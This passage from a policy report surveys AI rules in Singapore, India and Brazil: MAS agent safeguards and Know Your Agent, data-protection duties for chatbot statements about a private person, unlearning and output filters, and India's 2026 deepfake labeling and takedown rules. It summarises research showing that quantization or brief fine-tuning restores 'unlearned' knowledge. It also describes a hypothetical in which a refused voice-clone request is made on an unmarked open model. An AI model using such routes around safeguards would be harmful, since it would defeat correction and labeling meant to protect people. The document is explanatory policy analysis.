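Limits like these are much easier to test than a demand for fairness or explainability. A tester can propose a payment of S$5,001 from a test account and see whether the money moves. But Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the white paper is not regulatory guidance and sets no supervisory expectations. Supervisors will instead use MAS's guidelines, which are less testable and contain little about what an agent may do.

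### Know Your Agent

In the example above, the bank supplied the agent and knew what it was. Agents that customers get elsewhere are harder to deal with. Some people give these agents their banking passwords, and the agents' logins then look ordinary to the bank. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against sharing passwords this way at the Singapore FinTech Festival on November 19, 2026, because there is too little assurance that the agents are safe.

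Chia announced that MAS would develop a protocol called Know Your Agent, a name that echoes "know your customer", the identity checks banks make on their customers. Goh (2026) reports in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* that financial institutions will use the protocol to learn who an AI agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The institution can then decide what to allow the agent to do and give it a separate secure channel.

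If the importer used an agent from a start-up, the bank would receive the owner's mandate along with the agent's identity, but it wouldn't have to accept the mandate in full. If the agent had no track record, the bank might allow only S$500 per payment, even if the owner had allowed S$2,000. This fits Chia's principle that agents with more discretion and more impact need stronger controls.

The protocol doesn't exist yet, and two problems look difficult. The first is that it can only help with agents that identify themselves. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, points out that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where a service may be unable to tell them from the customer. It therefore recommends limits on the action itself, such as spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the customer, which work whether the customer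 or an agent is acting. For example, the importer's bank could ask the owner to confirm any payment to a new account.

The other problem is liability. Suppose the agent pays the same S$1,500 invoice twice, in two different weeks. Every check passes, because the supplier is on the list, the amounts are within the limits, and the agent has proved its identity. Should the importer, the bank or the start-up bear the loss? Chia asked who is responsible when agents make mistakes or exceed their instructions, and MAS has not yet answered. The answer will affect behavior, because whoever has to pay for mistakes has the strongest reason to prevent them.

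MAS also plans a sandbox, a controlled setting for trials, with the Future of Finance Institute. In one of its two use cases, an agent would watch a company's cash and upcoming bills and decide when to move money, using tokenized deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens). The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its own controls and terms for accepting each instruction. In the other use case, customers' agents would make payments, and the bank or payment company would first check each agent's identity and authority. These trials could show how often the checks stop legitimate payments, which matters because owners who get too many confirmation requests will start to approve them without reading.

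### Arguments about the soft approach

MAS has relied on guidelines, handbooks and trials instead of binding rules on AI. The main argument for this approach is speed. Between January and November 2026, Singapore produced a national framework for agents, two handbooks for finance, SAFR, the final guidelines and the plan for Know Your Agent. A statute with fixed limits for agents would probably have taken longer, as Brazil's stalled AI bill suggests, and might already need amending.

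As in India, flexibility also suits a sector that ranges from very large banks to small firms. MAS reported that respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. Financial firms and their associations, such as ASIFMA (2026), which represents Asia's securities industry, have an obvious interest in rules that leave them discretion, so this support is weaker evidence than it sounds.

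Conventus Law judged the draft guidelines less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected their detailed controls to require major compliance work. A bank that has to list every use of AI, rate it and justify its controls may well find problems that a narrow rule would miss.

The main objection to India's guidance, that nobody can tell from it how well a model has to behave, also applies to these documents. MAS has moved quickly only on the documents with the least force. Firms should meet the life-cycle controls by October 2028, nearly three years after the draft guidelines.

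Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, wants tighter limits on AI agents. He said in November 2026 that existing safeguards may not contain the risks of agents that trade quickly and independently (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). He compared an agent to a human portfolio manager, who doesn't need approval for every trade but does have to stay within boundaries, and he saw no reason to give an agent looser ones. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in June that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (*Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, The Business Times, 2026).

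The government may go further. The day before MAS issued its guidelines, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, was considering stronger safeguards as systems become more autonomous. MAS will ask the financial sector in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

The soft approach is easier to defend for customers' agents than for chatbots that advise customers. Nobody has much experience yet with agents that deal with a bank under a customer's mandate, and a fixed rule could easily get the details wrong. But banks have used chatbots for years, and MAS could already publish a minimum set of test questions without choosing a pass mark. For agents that banks run themselves, MAS could make the simplest part of SAFR a supervisory expectation, so that every agent that moves money should have a spending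 limit it can't change.

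## Data-protection acts in India, Brazil and Singapore: personal data in a model's answers

The guidance from India's and Singapore's financial regulators affects a model only when a financial firm uses it, whereas data-protection acts cover nearly every company that handles information about people. Legislators wrote these acts with databases in mind. A shop that keeps a customer's address in a table can change the row when the customer moves and delete it when the customer closes the account. A language model has no such row, but it may still be able to answer questions about the customer.

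The acts cover a model's answers about people because their definitions are broad. India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023. The official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual and includes dissemination and "otherwise making available" in processing. Brazil's general data-protection law, the LGPD, also defines processing broadly. *Brazilian Data Protection Law* (2018), the English translation by the country's data-protection authority, the ANPD, lists production and transmission among many kinds of processing. So a company whose chatbot writes a paragraph about a named person is processing personal data, even if it keeps no file on that person.

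False statements that a model invents about a person probably count as personal data too. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA) explicitly includes them, defining personal data as data about an identifiable individual "whether true or not". The Indian and Brazilian definitions don't mention truth, but both laws let people have inaccurate data corrected, which would make little sense if the laws didn't cover false data.

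| | India (DPDP Act) | Brazil (LGPD) | Singapore (PDPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Required if the data is likely to feed a decision about the person or go to another company (s. 8) | Accurate and up to date, as far as the purpose requires (art. 6) | Reasonable effort, under conditions like India's (s. 23) |
| Correction on request | Only for data processed with consent (s. 12) | Yes, with or without consent (art. 18) | Yes, unless the company has reasonable grounds to refuse (s. 22) |
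| Erasure | When consent ends or the purpose is over (s. 8, 12) | For excessive or unlawfully processed data, and on request for data processed with consent (art. 18) | No right to it, but companies must stop keeping identifiable data they no longer need (s. 25) |
| Children | Parental consent under 18; no tracking, targeted advertising or harmful processing (s. 9) | Best interests of the child; parental consent for younger children (art. 14) | Nothing specific in the act; the regulator has guidelines |
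| Automated decisions | No right to a review | Right to a review and to information on the criteria (art. 20) | No right to a review |
| Public data | Exempt if the person published it or a law required publication (s. 3) | Usable, with regard to purpose, good faith and public interest (art. 7) | No consent needed |

### When India's duties begin

Brazil's and Singapore's laws have applied for years, but most of India's has not started. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued the detailed rules, MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), on November 13, 2025, and the government set three starting dates for the act and the rules:

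- November 13, 2025: the definitions, the legal basis for a Data Protection Board and the power to make rules.
- November 13, 2026: registration of consent managers, licensed services through which people will be able to give and withdraw consent.
- May 13, 2027: every Indian duty in the table, along with the penalties.

Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* counts from November 14 and gives May 14, 2027 as the start of the main duties. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has said he wants to shorten the transition, according to IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era*. But a year later, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the start date as May 13, 2027.

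In December 2026, a company whose chatbot spreads falsehoods about a private person in India breaches no duty under the DPDP Act. Defamation law still applies, as does section 43A of the Information Technology Act, an older provision on careless handling of sensitive data.

India's Data Protection Board also has no chairperson or members to hear complaints. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) quotes a ministry official as saying that the appointments were not final on November 14, six months after the ministry had invited applications. Once the Board can impose penalties, the maximum will be 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion), according to Nyaykosh's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, a page on a government site.

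### One answer under three laws

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who Maria Fernandes the physiotherapist is. People in Goa, São Paulo and Singapore all have that name, so the same case can run through all three laws, with India's duties as they will be from May 2027. Maria has never used the chatbot. The answer makes three claims about her:

1. She treats sports injuries. This is true and comes from her own website.
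2. She works at a certain hospital. She left it in 2021, but the model learned this from a newspaper article of 2019.
3. The licensing board suspended her for insurance fraud. The model made this up.

**India.** The act doesn't apply to the information about Maria's sports injuries, because she published it herself. It does apply to the claim about the hospital, because that information came from a newspaper that wasn't legally required to publish it. The company therefore needs either Maria's consent or one of the "legitimate uses" in section 7, such as a medical emergency or compliance with a court order, and it has neither. The claim about the hospital would be unlawful even if Maria still worked there. The fraud claim would also be unlawful even if it were true, unless she or an official register had made the fraud public.

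A literal reading would stop a chatbot from repeating most of what newspapers report about anyone, including politicians. The Board is unlikely to enforce the act that strictly. The government can also exempt whole classes of companies from any provision during the first five years, and it can free start-ups from the accuracy duty and the general duty to erase. A developer might claim the act's exemption for research to cover training, but that exemption would be hard to apply to a commercial product that answers questions about Maria.

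The right to correction doesn't help Maria, because it covers only data for which she has "previously given consent", and she never gave any. This is odd, because it excludes the people whose data the company had the least right to use. Maria would instead have to complain that the company had no legal ground to process her data. She would go first to the company's grievance system, which has a 90-day limit under the rules, and then to the Board, which can order changes and impose a fine.

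**Brazil.** The company doesn't need Maria's consent to use information she has clearly made public. For the newspaper article, it would probably rely on legitimate interests, a ground that lets a company process data without consent unless the person's fundamental rights outweigh its interest. The data must also be accurate and up to date, as far as the purpose requires, so a chatbot that tells people where Maria works must give her current workplace. The invented suspension breaches the accuracy requirement under any interpretation.

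Maria can demand a correction even though she never consented to the use of her data. If the company can't make the correction immediately, it must reply with the factual or legal reasons. It must also tell any company with which it shared the data about the correction, unless that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. She can petition the ANPD, go to a consumer-protection body or sue. Article 42 provides compensation for moral as well as financial damage, which matters because a rumor of fraud could hurt her long before she lost any income.

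**Singapore.** The website and the newspaper article are publicly available, so the company doesn't need consent to use them. The suspension isn't publicly available, because nobody published it. Maria can ask the company to correct errors in data it possesses or controls. If it refuses, it must at least annotate the data with the correction she asked for. The company could argue that it doesn't possess a sentence its model has yet to write, or that the claim is "derived" data, which the PDPA exempts from correction. The second argument seems weak because the model made up the claim, and it's unclear what data the claim would derive from.

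The accuracy duties in India and Singapore also depend on the user's purpose. They probably don't apply if the user is just curious, but they do if a clinic is using the chatbot to decide whether to hire Maria. The clinic would also have this duty if it passed her details to the chatbot. If the clinic's software then rejects her without human involvement, Brazil's law lets her request a review and ask for the criteria, though a 2019 amendment removed the requirement that a person conduct the review. India has no equivalent right. Its nearest rule requires companies that the government designates as "significant" to check that their algorithms are not likely to put people's rights at risk.

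If Maria were 15, India's act would also ban processing that is likely to harm a child's well-being, which is close to a requirement on model behavior. An invented story about her expulsion from school could well fall under that ban. In Brazil, the company would have to show that answering questions about her was in her best interest, which seems very hard.

The company could have avoided most of this with a better answer. A chatbot that searched the web before replying, as many can, could describe Maria's practice with a link to her website, add that an article from 2019 placed her at the hospital, and leave out anything for which it found no source. Including the date makes the outdated claim accurate. Such an answer would satisfy Brazil's and Singapore's laws fairly well, but under the literal reading of India's act, the chatbot would have to leave out the article too.

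### Why a company can't just delete Maria

Companies can delete or correct the copies of Maria's data in ordinary files, such as search indexes, saved chats and training documents. Doing the same in the model is difficult because each training document slightly changes a very large number of weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. None of these weights corresponds to Maria alone, since those that help the model name her hospital also help it write about other hospitals and other people called Maria.

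The most thorough remedy is to remove every document about her and retrain the model from scratch, which no company will do for one request. Even that has limits. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output, and points out that a model can produce things that were not in its training data. The fraud claim is an example, because no document contains it and so there is nothing to remove.

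Researchers have tried "unlearning" methods that need less computation, giving the model a little extra training so that it stops producing certain material but otherwise works as before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods on news and book text in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight with only 4 bits, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%.

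Compressing a model can undo unlearning because compression rounds the weights, and unlearning changes them very little to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.512 to 0.508. Rounded to one decimal place, both become 0.5, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. A company's full-size model could therefore pass a test, while the compressed version it releases for phones gives Maria's old job in its answers again.

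Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that a few steps of further training can also undo unlearning. They had more success when they trained a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, since the old abilities mostly didn't carry over. But this took 60–80% of the computation of a full retraining, and the experiments tested the removal of skills such as arithmetic, not facts about private people. A developer might do this once to remove a dangerous subject, but couldn't repeat it each time someone asked for a correction.

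The LGPD defines erasure as removing data stored in a database, and a database as a "structured set of personal data". A developer could argue that a model's weights are not structured in that sense, so there is nothing to erase. Article 16 also requires erasure only within the "technical limits of the activities". Neither point exempts a model's answer from the law, because writing and sending personal data is processing, wherever the data came from.

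### Output filters and suppression lists

A company will probably leave the model as it is and give its output filter a suppression list, a list of names or claims to keep out of answers. Maria's entry would block any answer that links her to insurance fraud.

A filter works within hours, even on claims the model invented, which have no source to delete. The company can also carry the filter's list over to its next model. For someone like Maria, who mainly wants people to stop reading that she is a fraudster, a good filter achieves most of what erasure would.

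A filter can still miss the claim, though. If a user asks about "the physio who left the hospital in 2021", or asks in Konkani, the model may answer in words that the filter doesn't detect. Suppose users ask about Maria 500 times a year, the model repeats the claim in a fifth of its answers, and the filter catches 95% of those. Five people a year will still read it. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's filter.

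A filter can also block too much. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", and OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. If 300 people share Maria's name, a block on the name hides all of them, including physiotherapists who want clients to find them. The company could narrow the filter by also storing Maria's profession, city and former employer, but it would then be building a file on her, and data-protection law was written to limit such files.

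Whether a filter counts as compliance depends on the remedy. It fits "erasure" poorly under all three laws. It is closer to "blocking", which Brazil's article 18 also offers, but blocking is meant to be a temporary suspension of processing. For a correction, the company could pair the filter with an instruction to give the right information whenever someone asks about Maria. This resembles Singapore's annotation, and a regulator could test it from the outside.

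From May 2027, India will require companies to keep personal data and the logs of its processing for at least a year, even if the user deletes the account. The company would therefore have to stop the chatbot from repeating the claim about fraud but keep a record of every time it had done so.

### Brazil's order against Meta

The best-known Brazilian case concerned training data. In June 2024, Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on people's public posts. On July 2, Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop at once. The order covered all Meta products and extended to people who don't use them, according to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024). People without accounts can still appear in a friend's photos or posts.

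Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's reasons. Meta relied on legitimate interests, but photos and posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sex life, and the LGPD doesn't allow that ground for sensitive data. The ANPD also thought that people who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected this use. Meta had told its European users about the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians could learn of it only from the privacy policy page, and they had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The policy also didn't explain how the training served the interests of children.

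Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but on July 10 the agency upheld the suspension because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence. On August 30, it accepted a more detailed plan and lifted the suspension, except for data from people under 18. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before the new processing began, make the opt-out form easier to reach, offer it to non-users, and replace identifying details with codes early in training. The notices began on September 3, as Reuters' *Brazil* (2024) reports.

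This was a real gain for Brazilians, and it took two months. But the ANPD left the main legal question, whether legitimate interests can justify AI training at all, to the continuing inspection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also remained unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilian posts before the order and what would happen to that data. If it had, the opt-out came too late for those posts, because it is difficult to make a model unlearn data. The ANPD examined notices, forms and legal grounds, but not what Meta's models would output about anyone.

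### From training data to outputs

The ANPD has since taken on more AI work. In one technical note, it compiled the responses to a consultation on its planned rules for AI (ANPD, 2025), and in another note it proposed AI as one of four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027 (ANPD, 2025). *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that the agency is setting up an AI center to build its technical capacity. Three companies are also testing products under supervision in the ANPD's sandbox until December 2026: a security product for AI agents, a railway management system and a medical assistant. According to TozziniFreire's summary, the findings from the first cycle mostly concern how the participants organize their work.

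The ANPD's enforcement cases under the LGPD have mainly concerned how organizations collect and use data. In August 2026, the agency fined TikTok R$153.7 million for failures in protecting children's data (ANPD, 2026). It also found five irregularities in the use of facial recognition on pupils in the state of Paraná, including obstruction of its inspectors, according to *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026).

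The ANPD's work on AI outputs has concerned intimate images. In early 2026, it acted over Grok, xAI's chatbot. An operational plan, ANPD (2026), scheduled monitoring in June and July 2026 of how AI services create and alter intimate content. The duties come from two 2026 decrees, one of which, the ANPD explains, is meant to protect women online. A tester can check compliance with such a duty by asking the service for a forbidden image, without having to determine what the model's weights contain.

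India has no ruling of either kind under its new act, since the Board has no members and most of its powers have not yet taken effect. Singapore's data-protection commission has relied on guidance. Its March 2024 guidelines explain when companies may use personal data to develop AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, and what to tell the people affected. They do little to answer Maria's question about what a chatbot may say about her.

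Brazil seems the most likely of the three to produce the first ruling on a chatbot's false statement about a private person. Its law is in force, doesn't make correction depend on consent, and lets people go to court without waiting for the regulator, the ANPD. That wait could be long. *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that 78% of the ANPD's sanction proceedings were still unresolved in November 2026. The court or regulator would have to decide whether a filter that usually works counts as a correction. If the ANPD insisted on removing the claim from the weights, no company with a large model could comply at a reasonable cost. A more workable order would require the company to stop the model from making the false claim, test the fix with many differently worded questions, and repeat the test with every new version of the model.

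## India's 2026 rules on synthetic images, audio and video

India's data-protection act will cover a chatbot's false statement about a private person from May 2027, but a more specific rule already covers a realistic fake video of that person. On February 10, 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended the IT Rules of 2021, which set out what intermediaries must do to keep their safe harbor. The amendment, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), took effect on February 20. It regulates tools that generate realistic media and platforms that carry such media. It also shortens the deadlines for removing any unlawful content, including posts made without AI.

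### The Gemini dispute and the 2024 advisory

MeitY had earlier tried to control what AI models say through an advisory. In February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had called his policies fascist, but gave more guarded answers about other leaders. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said this directly violated the IT Rules and criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

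On March 1, MeitY sent large platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians an under-tested or unreliable AI model, to label the model's output as possibly wrong, and to report back within 15 days. Start-up founders protested, and Chandrasekhar soon said the advisory didn't apply to start-ups. On March 15, MeitY replaced it with a version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labeling requirement.

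The advisory's permission requirement was unworkable, since every language model is unreliable to some degree. The 2026 rules are binding, unlike the advisory, but narrower. They cover synthetic images, audio and video, so they would not apply to text such as Gemini's answer about Modi.

### What counts as synthetic

"Synthetically generated information" must be an image, audio or video that someone artificially created or altered with a computer. It must also look or sound real and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for a real one. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. It covers a photorealistic portrait of a woman who doesn't exist, but not an obvious cartoon of Modi.

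The definition leaves out three kinds of material:

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as color adjustment or noise reduction, that doesn't materially change the meaning.
- Good-faith documents, slides, teaching materials and research outputs, including hypothetical examples, unless the result is a false document.
- Use of a computer only to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original.

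The last exclusion is hard to apply to dubbing. It clearly covers subtitles. An AI dub that has a Tamil speaker speaking Hindi in her own voice is also a translation, but it replaces the soundtrack, so it probably needs a label.

AI-generated text falls outside the definition, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*. The amendment gives no reason. MeitY's October 2025 draft had no such limit, and in August 2026 the current junior minister, Jitin Prasada, still counted synthetic text among the threats, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The narrower definition makes practical sense because people treat a recording, but not a paragraph, as evidence that something happened, and because a label on text disappears as soon as someone copies the words.

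Unlawful text is still subject to removal from platforms, but the special duties on generating tools don't apply to it. One odd result is that the tools must block synthetic media about preparing explosives, while a chatbot that writes out the instructions is outside this clause. Other laws may still apply to the chatbot.

### Duties of the tool and duties of the platform

| | Service that generates the media (rule 3(3)) | Large platform that carries it (rule 4(1A)) |
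|---|---|---|
| Size | Any | More than 5 million registered users in India |
| Unlawful media | Use technical measures to stop users from making it | Remove it after an order or a valid complaint |
| Visible label | On all other synthetic media | On media that the uploader or the platform's own checks identify as synthetic |
| Hidden mark | Embed data that identifies the tool, and don't let users remove it | No separate duty |
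| Users | Warn them about penalties for misuse | Ask whether each upload is synthetic, and check the answer |

A social network with a built-in image generator has both sets of duties. Rule 3(3) may also apply to a platform without a generator, because its wording covers services that enable people to share synthetic media.

The tool must take "reasonable and appropriate" measures to block synthetic media that breaks any Indian law, so one prohibited output doesn't prove a breach. The rule lists sexual material (from child abuse images to anything "vulgar" or "indecent"), false documents, media about making or obtaining explosives and arms, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. An outside tester can check whether the tool blocks such media by asking for a forged degree certificate or a clip of a minister announcing that a bank has failed.

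Deceptive depictions are the hardest to block because a voice-cloning service can't verify whether a politician really made a statement. The service could require proof of consent before cloning any voice, which would stop most fakes but also some harmless parody.

These duties apply only to intermediaries, and it isn't clear whether a stand-alone generator is one. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that this depends on the nature and functions of the service, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The penalty is the loss of safe harbor, which such a generator may never have had. That penalty is much more serious for a platform like Instagram, which could become liable for its users' posts.

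### The 10 percent label

The October 2025 draft called for a label covering at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. A two-minute song would have opened with 12 seconds of disclosure. Secondary accounts differ on whether the 2026 rules kept this requirement.

The gazette text does not include the 10% rule for labels or any other percentage. It requires visual labels to be prominent and "easily noticeable", and audio to begin with a prominent disclosure. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on February 26, corrected only the names of statutes. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) also reports that a flexible standard replaced the 10% rule. The whole February text has been law since February 20, although Singh describes its new removal deadlines as proposals and Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT rules* calls all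 of it a draft.

Under the flexible standard, artists don't have to cover a tenth of their picture with a label. But compliance is harder to test, since two people can disagree about whether a small gray label in the corner is easily noticeable.

### How hidden marks work

Anyone can crop out a visible label, so the rules also require a hidden mark. Tools can add this mark using either or both of two main techniques.

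Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that identifies the tool that made it. The tool computes a digital signature from both the record and the file, so a later change to either makes the signature invalid. The record is therefore hard to forge, but it is easy to delete. A screenshot does not include it, and many websites remove it from uploads.

A watermark is a change to the image or sound itself, too slight for people to notice. Suppose a tool divides a recording into 1,000 short pieces and makes each one slightly louder or quieter, following a secret list. In an unmarked recording, about 500 pieces will match the list by chance. If 600 match after someone has compressed the file, the recording almost certainly came from the tool, since chance would produce that many matches less than once in a billion tries. But if someone plays the clip through a speaker and records it on a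 phone, perhaps only 520 pieces will still match. About one in ten unmarked recordings would match at least that well, so the watermark is then only weak evidence.

The rules call for "permanent" metadata or another suitable mark "to the extent technically feasible". The mark has to identify the tool, not the person who used it. Like India's rules, China's labeling rules combine visible and hidden marks.

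Neither technique helps against someone who runs an open model at home and switches off the marking. Labels could make such a fake more convincing if people come to assume that anything unlabeled is real.

### Shorter deadlines

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
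| Certain other requests for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

When the police issue the notice, it must come from a specially authorized officer of at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General.

A platform that misses a deadline risks losing its safe harbor. Losing it is not a fine, and a court would still have to find that the content was illegal and the platform responsible. Under the amendment, platforms also keep their safe harbor when they remove content in compliance with the rules. A platform in doubt therefore has a strong legal reason to remove a post and little legal reason to keep it.

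### A cloned voice, hour by hour

Suppose Harpreet Gill is running for a state assembly, and a rival's supporter wants a recording in which Gill promises to end free electricity for farmers.

- **6:00 p.m.** The supporter asks a commercial voice-cloning service for the clip. The service refuses, as the rules require, so the supporter makes it on a laptop with an open model that adds no label or watermark.
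- **6:20 p.m.** The supporter uploads the clip to a large platform and declares that it isn't synthetic. The platform's detector finds no watermark and is otherwise unsure, so the clip appears without a label. The platform may still have complied, because its checks only need to be "reasonable and proportionate".
- **7:00 p.m.** Gill's campaign files a complaint about impersonation. The platform has until 9:00.
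- **7:45 p.m.** An authorized police officer sends a notice, with a deadline of 10:45.
- **8:40 p.m.** A moderator can't establish whether Gill said the words, and removes the clip.

If 100 people heard the clip at first and the audience doubled every 20 minutes, about 13,000 had heard it by 8:40. Under the old rules, the platform could have waited until 7:00 the next evening to act on the complaint, so the short deadline helps Gill a great deal.

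Because of the police notice, the platform must also use automated tools to find exact copies. A complaint alone wouldn't trigger this duty. The tools will miss a version that someone recorded off a speaker and can't detect copies in encrypted chats.

If the recording was genuine and Gill's campaign lied, the moderator would have had the same two hours and probably made the same choice. The uploader can complain, but the platform then has seven days to respond, and the election may be over by then.

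### Millions of automated removals

The search for exact copies has had the largest visible effect so far. Rule 4(4) used to require only that large platforms "endeavour" to use tools that find these copies, and the amendment made the tools mandatory. The rule covers copies of anything the platform has removed under a court order or government notice, so it mostly affects ordinary posts.

Vengattil and Kalra (2026) report in *What is Modi's automated takedown law* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to more legal requests. If so, each request now removes about 130 items on average, and a mistaken request removes far more than it used to. If 2% of requests were wrong, they would have taken down about 830 items under the old system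 and 109,000 under the new one.

*India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that agencies sent platforms official requests covering about 298,000 links between March and July 2026 through Sahyog, a government portal that opened in 2024. State authorities sent 82% of the links. Outsiders have trouble checking these requests. *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) reports that an information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police.

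The youth wing of the opposition Congress party argues that Meta's system catches far more than exact copies. The group's examples include a birthday greeting and a wedding invitation that share only the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. This may be because the system compares photographs rather than whole posts. If so, and an official ordered the removal of one post with a stock photo of Gandhi, every greeting with that photo would count as a copy. The rule doesn't make clear whether the "information" that must be identical is the picture or the post.

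Meta has also restricted the cartoonist Satish Acharya's account and the legal news site LiveLaw's videos about Supreme Court hearings. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) describes how the Instagram account of the satirical Cockroach Janata Party became temporarily unavailable in India in July, after a protest. One of the prime minister's posts was also removed, though the cause may have been different, and Meta apologized in August, according to *'Indian Law Is Not Meant To Be Taken Lightly'* (Kanchwala).

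Meta's figures show that it is enforcing the removal rules vigorously, but they don't measure how much of the synthetic media on its platforms is labeled.

### The court cases

No court has yet ruled on the February amendment. LiveLaw and the Youth Congress have both asked the Delhi High Court to strike down rule 4(4). The Youth Congress petition challenges the rule's constitutionality (Thapliyal, 2026, *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking*). At a hearing on December 3, Meta argued that the Youth Congress should first have gone to the company's grievance officer (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*). Meta's lawyer added that the challenge to the law is a matter between the Youth Congress and the government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). The next hearing is on January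 18, 2027.

Older cases concern the removal orders themselves. The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to the Sahyog portal in September 2025, and X appealed. In the Bombay High Court, the comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging the portal and an amendment to the IT Rules, and the court gave the government until July 29, 2026 to respond (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*).

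The challengers can rely on *Shreya Singhal*, a 2015 Supreme Court judgment. The court upheld the government's power to block online content under section 69A of the IT Act because the grounds were narrow, orders had to give written reasons, and the speaker could be heard. Notices sent through Sahyog can cite any law, and Sinha describes them as a parallel system without those safeguards.

### Speed and free speech

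Officials defend the deadlines by arguing that the previous 36-hour limit was too long once content had gone viral. This argument is convincing for intimate images, because a moderator can recognize a nude picture in seconds, the person in it has asked for its removal, and a mistaken removal harms hardly anyone. America's Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images, which is long enough for a picture to reach everyone the victim knows.

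The three-hour deadline is much harder to justify when a notice concerns political speech. Someone has to judge whether the post is illegal, and the official who wants it removed has already done so. The platform has no time and little incentive to disagree, and the author may learn of the order only when the post disappears. Automated systems then apply that one official's judgment to everyone who shared the post.

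The government could keep the two-hour rule for intimate images and still fix much of this. It could require platforms to tell the author at once which order led to the removal, and to answer appeals within hours instead of seven days. It could also delay automated matching until someone independent of the agency had reviewed the order. This would let some copies of harmful posts circulate for longer, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff during an election.

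### Pending changes

MeitY is considering further amendments. One, published in April 2026, would require a visible label throughout a video, so a notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. Another would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's written advisories or risk losing their safe harbor. Industry associations object that this would turn informal guidance into law without Parliament. In its *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026), Amnesty International called for the draft's immediate withdrawal. In August, an official said the ministry might adopt the clause on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

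Under this clause, each advisory would have to name its legal basis and be consistent with the IT Act and the rules. The March 2024 advisory would probably have failed that test, because neither the act nor the rules require a company to get permission before it releases a model. But the ministry could bring back the 10% requirement without amending the rules again, by issuing a binding advisory on what counts as a prominent label.

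## Brazil: election rules, court rulings and child protection without a general AI law

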